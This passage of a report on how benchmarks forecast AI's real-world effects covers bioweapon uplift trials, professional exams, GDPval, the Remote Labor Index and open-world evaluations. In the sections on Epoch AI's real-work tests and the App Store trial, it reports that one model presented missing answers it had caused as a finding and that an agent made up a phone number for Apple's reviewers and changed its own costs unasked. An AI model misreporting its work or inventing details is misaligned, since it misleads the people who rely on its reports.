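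The obstacle is a shortage of trials. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine public evaluations of AI's help with harmful tasks, but only five report a value of U, and none measured more than three models on the same task. The table below combines the three values from one Anthropic study with scores on two invented tests, and adds an invented future model. The formulas include a constant because a useless model should have a U of about 1, not 0.

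| Model | Measured U | Invented test A | Invented test B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 1.32 | 20% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.82 | 30% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.97 | 33% | 95% |
| Future model | Unknown | 60% | 99% |

The formula U = 0.32 + 0.05A fits all three trials perfectly, and so does U = 1.02 + 0.01B, with A and B in percentage points. For the future model, the first predicts an uplift of 3.3 and the second 2.0. Using both tests together doesn't help, because infinitely many pairs of weights fit equally well. Test B is also nearly saturated, and even a perfect score would predict an uplift of only 2.02. Observational scaling laws avoid some of these problems because researchers can fit them on dozens of models.

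Measured values of U are also inconsistent. For Claude Sonnet 3.7, the studies in the review give 1.32, 1.5 and 2.1, depending on the task and study. Mid-2025 models gave a U of 0.79 for finishing the core laboratory tasks and 5.4 on the VCT. A model's benchmark scores are the same whichever task people use it for, so the regression would need separate weights for each kind of task, leaving even fewer trials for each. When very few people succeed unaided, one or two people's results can change U substantially. If three people instead of five had finished in Active Site's internet group, U would have been 1.32 instead of 0.79.

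More trials would help, but time is a bigger obstacle than money. In reflections published by METR (2026), one of the trial's senior authors puts its cost at $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for creating the VCT. The trial took four people more than a year, and companies released four new frontier models while it ran. The author proposes a trial every six months. At that rate, ten data points would take five years unless each trial tested several models separately.

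### How companies used the scores

Companies didn't wait for such evidence. As METR explains, they could once cite scores below expert level as a reason to think that a model was not dangerous. Once models beat the experts, companies could no longer use the tests this way. The same happened with hacking tests when models saturated them.

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices trying to develop biological weapons. The best-known case is Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released under stricter protections called AI Safety Level 3. Benchmark scores were one reason for the decision, and Zhang and colleagues note that Anthropic's own uplift trials also contributed. In one trial, people with access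 to Opus 4 scored 2.5 times as high as a control group when drafting plans to acquire biological weapons.

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) became a routine part of AI safety testing. SecureBio's *2025 in Review* reports that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI cited the organization's evaluations in model reports or risk policies. SecureBio also acknowledges that nobody yet knows how benchmark scores translate into real-world risk.

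In Zhang and colleagues' study, 89.6% of participants with AI gave no sign of trouble getting past the models' safeguards. But only 11% used Opus 4, which came out halfway through the study, so this is mostly evidence about models without its stricter protections.

### False alarm or early warning

The laboratory trial is the best evidence for the view that the VCT results were a false alarm. Models beat most virologists on the test, and experts had said such a score would multiply the risk by five, but novices with those same models completed the core work no more often than novices with a search engine. Acting on a false alarm also does harm, because safeguards that are too broad block legitimate questions from scientists.

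The opposing argument is that expert advice is dangerous in itself. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* argues that risk has been low partly because top programs have trained only a few hundred virologists, and that public models with the same skills raise the risk by orders of magnitude. This assumes that having access to a model is roughly equivalent to having a virologist's skills. The trial tested something close to that assumption, which proved badly wrong for novices in 2025.

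Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a weak defense. The Active Site trial also found AI's clearest benefit in basic skills. Novices may be the wrong group to watch, however. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five worrying cases that Anthropic disclosed in September, all involving scientists who used Claude. Trained people can frame a question well and recognize a bad answer, so a test written by experts may be a better guide to what AI can do for them than for novices. The trial provides no evidence about trained scientists.

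Both sides can be right, because they are judging different uses of the test. The VCT was a false alarm as a forecast of what beginners could do in a laboratory in 2025, but it didn't have to be right every time to be a reason to start building safeguards. On the experts' estimates, a rise in annual risk from 0.3% to 1.5% means at least 1,200 more expected deaths a year. With only a one-in-ten chance that the test was a true warning, the figure would be 120, which would still justify a good deal of inconvenience to users. The inputs are rough guesses, but the conclusion holds unless they are far too high.

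Timing is another reason to act early. Active Site published its results in February 2026, ten months after o3's VCT score. METR's author thinks companies' biology filters probably took teams of engineers months to build. A company that waited for a trial to show danger before it started building filters would have had a dangerous model on the market in the meantime.

The early-warning reading is hard to disprove, because its supporters can credit the safeguards if no attack happens. Repeating the laboratory trial with newer models would be a fairer test, and the two sides expect different results. Parry and colleagues' forecasters predicted that only 7% of novices with AI would finish the core tasks in a 2026 repeat, and 11% in 2030. Rodriguez and colleagues think the better advice from 2026 models could produce noticeably more uplift. The forecasters said they would raise their estimate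 of epidemic risk from 0.3% to 0.7% if 25% of novices finished with AI and 5% without it.

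## Professional exams, freelance projects and paid work

AI models passed the American licensing exams for lawyers and doctors in early 2023, but people still do both jobs, with AI helping on some of the tasks. The exam results seemed to be an early sign that AI systems would do whole jobs. That shift has not happened yet, so the lead time from the exams is already more than three and a half years and still growing.

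### The exams of 2023

In March 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had scored 298 out of 400 on a simulated Uniform Bar Exam, which most American states use to license lawyers. That was enough to pass in all of those states, and OpenAI placed it around the top 10% of test takers. A month earlier, Kung and colleagues had found that ChatGPT scored at or near the pass mark on all three parts of the medical licensing exam. Microsoft researchers soon reported that GPT-4 scored more than 20 points above that mark.

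GPT-4's reported bar exam percentile was too high. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, found that it compared GPT-4 with February candidates, many of whom had failed the previous July.

| Comparison group | GPT-4's percentile overall | GPT-4's percentile on essays |
|---|---|---|
| February candidates (the original claim) | About 90th | |
| July candidates | Below 69th | About 48th |
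| First-time candidates | About 62nd | About 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | About 48th | About 15th |

GPT-4's score is the same in every row of the table. Its weakest results were on the essays, the part of the exam most like a lawyer's written work.

Neither law nor medicine shrank. In June 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a filing that cited fake court cases generated by ChatGPT. The National Association for Law Placement later reported that a record 93.4% of 2024 law graduates had jobs ten months after graduating. In medicine, Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors written cases to diagnose. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 76% and doctors without it scored 74%, which was not a significant difference. GPT-4 on its own scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

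The exams showed that models had the knowledge being tested. Licensing boards can rely on a knowledge exam because candidates also spend years in training, where they learn skills such as questioning a patient or advising a client. A model's exam score doesn't show whether it has those skills.

### Two tests made from paid work

OpenAI introduced GDPval in September 2025 to test models on work products instead of exam questions. According to Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, OpenAI picked 44 largely digital occupations from the nine industries that contribute most to American GDP and had professionals write 30 tasks for each occupation. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment maker has to prepare a price quote in Excel and look up the international standards it must meet. Experts compare the AI's work with a professional's and choose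 the better one or call a tie.

The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released a month later, uses projects that freelancers had already completed for clients on Upwork. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* counts 358 freelancers, and Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* puts their work at more than 6,000 hours in total. One client wanted a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five animations of it, which took the freelancer 60 hours. Three evaluators decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would find the AI's files at least as good as the freelancer's.

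| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,320, written for the test | 240 real projects |
| Usual output | Text and office documents | Designs, video, 3D models, audio |
| Average time for a person | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Top score at launch | 47.6% | 2.5% |
| Top score in February 2026 | 74% | 4% |

In February 2026, AI matched or beat professionals on about 75% of the tasks in one test and 4% of the projects in the other. Both figures are the share of tasks on which the AI's work was at least as good as a person's, so scoring rules can't explain the difference.

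Project length probably isn't the main reason AI models fail at freelance projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* found that success on the Remote Labor Index does not fall as projects get longer. Models fail at some jobs that are quick for a professional, such as transcribing music, and finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours. Because success doesn't fall with length, a time horizon can't summarize what models can do on these projects.

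The type of output probably matters more. The Remote Labor Index includes only projects that evaluators can judge by looking or listening, and models are much weaker at visual work than at text. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) cites a finding that METR's time horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight.

The test setup also held scores down at first. Agents had one hour per project and little of the right software. Photoshop, for example, doesn't run on the Linux computers they used. Claude Opus 4.5 was tested after much of this had been fixed, and it still scored only about 4%.

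GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both depend on subjective human judgment. Justified Posteriors, an economics podcast, notes that GDPval's human graders agreed on only about 70% of comparisons. Scale Labs reports 94.4% agreement for the Remote Labor Index, but this is very little evidence of reliable grading because agents fail nearly every project. Two evaluators who each passed a random 2.5% of projects would agree 95% of the time.

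### From six projects to 38

In July 2026 the Center for AI Safety published new results for the Remote Labor Index. Claude Fable 5 scored 15.8%, or 38 of the 240 projects, compared with six projects for the best agent when the index launched. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%.

The top score had risen by about 0.25 log-odds a month since launch, faster than scores on SWE-bench Verified rose before the coding shift of late 2025. At that rate it would pass 50% early in 2027. But the set-up had also changed a lot, and agents now had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent that criticized each draft. Opus 4.8 had nearly the same set-up as Fable 5 and scored about half as high, so the better model probably accounts for a good part of the rise. The comparison is slightly uneven because Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project and Opus 4.8 had $50,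 though Fable 5 also costs more per token.

Human grading is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety also tried an AI judge. The center set the judge's threshold so that the pass rate for four earlier models matched the rate from human graders, about 3%, and then used the judge to grade newer models.

| Model | Human evaluators | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

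The judge ranked the models well but roughly doubled or tripled the newer models' scores. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom and delivered it with a crude 3D model that didn't match. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice the mismatch, and operating 3D software is one of the things current models do worst. Anyone following the judge's scores would have thought freelance work was changing much sooner than it was.

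### Epoch AI tests its own replacements

In February 2026 Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, asked AI agents to do three of his own tasks: rebuild an interactive website for an economic model, write a newsletter article, and copy a finished article from Google Docs to two websites. The agents failed at all three. Even after about forty comments from Ho, the newsletter article had so many small errors that he would rather have rewritten it from scratch. He gave each task a 5% or 10% chance of success by the end of 2026, and a 50% chance by dates between late 2027 and early 2029.

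Epoch AI then turned the exercise into a regular test. In the October round, six models attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and research design (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model got its own Google account and about as much background as a new employee would. It had one attempt at each task, with no human help.

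In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), staff graded AI models' work against a rubric listing what they would expect from a colleague. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average. In one research task, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a finding about the models.

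The November round in the series covered six newer models. As Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, none met Epoch AI's standard for employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, although the two roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analyzing a data center. On research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they preferred their own work to better work by people.

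The 17-point gap is a reason not to treat a capability index as a measure of usefulness at work. The gap is also a noisy measurement. With 11 tasks and one attempt at each, as in October, two or three tasks could account for most of it.

A model can average 82% and still finish no tasks, for the same reason that all-or-nothing scoring hid GPT-3's gradual gains in arithmetic. Suppose a task has 20 requirements and a model meets each one independently 82% of the time. It would meet all 20 in about 2% of attempts, and would need 97% on each requirement to have an even chance. Real requirements aren't independent, but the average is probably still a better early signal than the share of tasks finished.

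The finding is less bleak than it sounds. Hong and colleagues had already dropped a simple chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time, and Epoch AI now partly automates that work. If Epoch AI keeps removing tasks that models master, models will keep doing poorly on the ones that remain.

### Poor tests or slow employers

AI has changed jobs much less than it has changed benchmark scores, and Epoch AI puts much of the blame on the benchmarks. *The real reason AI benchmarks haven't reflected economic impacts* quotes Epoch's argument that language-model researchers in 2016 didn't think their systems could do useful work, so they may have deliberately built cheap, simple stand-ins for that work. Hong and colleagues add that benchmark makers often choose tasks the latest models can almost do, rather than tasks a job requires, and prefer ones that are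 easy to grade. Developers sometimes also train models for the tests. On this view, scores have risen faster than economic usefulness because a higher score mostly shows that models can now do what they recently just missed, which may still be far from what a job requires.

GDPval was an expensive attempt to do better. In February 2026, Epoch AI argued that even GDPval was falling short as a leading indicator, because models had reached parity with experts and the economic effects were still small. That judgment was premature, because GPT-5.2, the model that reached parity, was two months old, and a leading indicator should move before the effect it predicts.

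Coverage is a more lasting problem. *Toward agent benchmarks that reflect human work* summarizes a study in which GDPval covered 47.8% of work activities, more than any other benchmark, and all the benchmarks together covered 56.5%, so a model could get full marks on all of them and still be untested on much of what people do at work. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) think breadth is the wrong goal, and their own benchmark covers only fields where they expect AI to matter most, such as chip design and finance. Such a benchmark may predict revenue well, but it is less useful for predicting when AI will do a typical office job.

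The rival explanation is that organizations change slowly. The economic historian Paul David made the classic version of this argument in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Electric motors took about forty years to transform American factories, largely because owners had to rebuild plants designed around a central steam engine. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, assume that AI spreads more slowly than its capabilities grow. Potts (2026), in *A New Report Reveals Why Robots Aren’t Taking Your Job Anytime Soon*, reports that researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis found less adoption at work than the industry's claims suggest. But low adoption could mean either that employers are slow to change or that the models are not good enough.

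The Remote Labor Index helps separate them. A freelancer's client buys a finished file and could buy it from an AI system without reorganizing anything. Fable 5 still fell short on 84% of projects, so capability was the main obstacle for this kind of work in mid-2026. Programmers also took up coding agents within months of the agents becoming good enough, and Epoch AI began using AI for simple charts soon after AI could make them.

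Medicine better supports the organizational explanation. GPT-4 alone diagnosed written cases better than doctors who could use it, so the doctors had access to the capability but gained little from it. Licensing and legal liability slow adoption further. One of the hosts of Justified Posteriors argues that much office work consists of coordinating people, which AI doesn't replace by writing a better report.

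If that is right, the delay will vary by job. AI should take over freelance design soon after it can do the work well, so the Remote Labor Index would be a fairly good early signal there. In hospitals, even a perfect score on a realistic test might come many years before the job changes.

A third possibility is that real work simply makes every task harder by about the same factor. *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025) calls this a "messiness tax" and suggests that it may multiply the length of task a model can handle by a constant c, which is less than 1. If benchmark horizons keep doubling at a steady rate, real work then follows the benchmarks with a fixed delay:

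delay = doubling time × log₂(1/c)

If AI's time horizon on real tasks is a tenth of its horizon on benchmarks, and horizons double every 3.6 months, capability on real tasks trails benchmarks by 12 months. With the 33-fold gap that Naam found at OpenAI, the delay would be 18 months. Benchmarks would then be excellent leading indicators once forecasters had measured the delay. But this calculation works only where longer tasks are harder for AI, which isn't true on the Remote Labor Index. It also leaves out the time employers need to adopt AI.

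### Watching one long task closely

Kapoor and colleagues propose a different kind of test, the *open-world evaluation*. An agent gets one or a few long tasks, usually involving real customers, websites or companies. People may step in when something unrelated to the skill being tested blocks the agent, such as a CAPTCHA. Researchers then read the record of what the agent did instead of relying on a single score. The paper, published in May 2026, also introduced CRUX, a project to run such evaluations regularly.

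For the first one, the team asked an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 to build a simple iPhone app and get it into the App Store. The agent wrote a breathing-exercise app, published a privacy policy, filled in Apple's forms and submitted everything in about 45 minutes. Apple approved the app ten days later.

A pass-or-fail score would have left out several details of the agent's work on the app. People had to intervene five times, four times because of Apple's rules or a software crash and once because the agent couldn't find login details it already had. The records also showed that the agent made up a phone number for Apple's reviewers and, without anyone asking, cut its running costs from $35 to $3 an hour. The app has a sound switch that does nothing.

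Such a test could give an earlier warning than a benchmark. A benchmark would probably have recorded a failure when Apple's login system blocked the agent or when the software crashed, even though the agent could do nearly everything else. Benchmarks also run hundreds of tasks on small budgets, so they measure what a model usually does cheaply. The first sign of a new capability is more likely to be something a model does once, with a large budget and some help. Anthropic's experiment in building a C compiler, for example, cost about $20,000.

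But one success is weak evidence. If twenty teams each try a task at which their agent has a 5% chance of success, at least one will probably have a success to announce. There is also no record yet of open-world evaluations preceding capability shifts. In the App Store case, the warning may already have been late, since Kapoor and colleagues note that Apple's reviews seemed to be slowing, possibly because of apps written with coding agents.

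Comparing models this way would be expensive. Researchers would need about 93 runs of each agent to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between one that succeeds half the time and one that succeeds 70% of the time. At about $1,000 per run, which is what the App Store trial cost, the comparison would cost around $186,000. Nearly all of the $1,000 was spent on checking whether Apple had replied. A better set-up could cut that cost roughly tenfold, but each run would still take days and add to Apple's review queue.

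Comparisons over time are even harder because Apple can change its rules and the web keeps growing. The team also published its full records so that others could check its conclusions, and a future agent might find them and follow the same steps.

Epoch AI's tests on its own work are a compromise between the two methods. They use real tasks and human judgment, but every model gets the same tasks and rubric, so scores can show a trend. In August, Epoch AI predicted many more tests of real work, perhaps as repeated case studies. Its polling shows that people who use AI at work still mostly use it for only part of a task, so a shift toward using it for whole tasks would be another sign to watch for.
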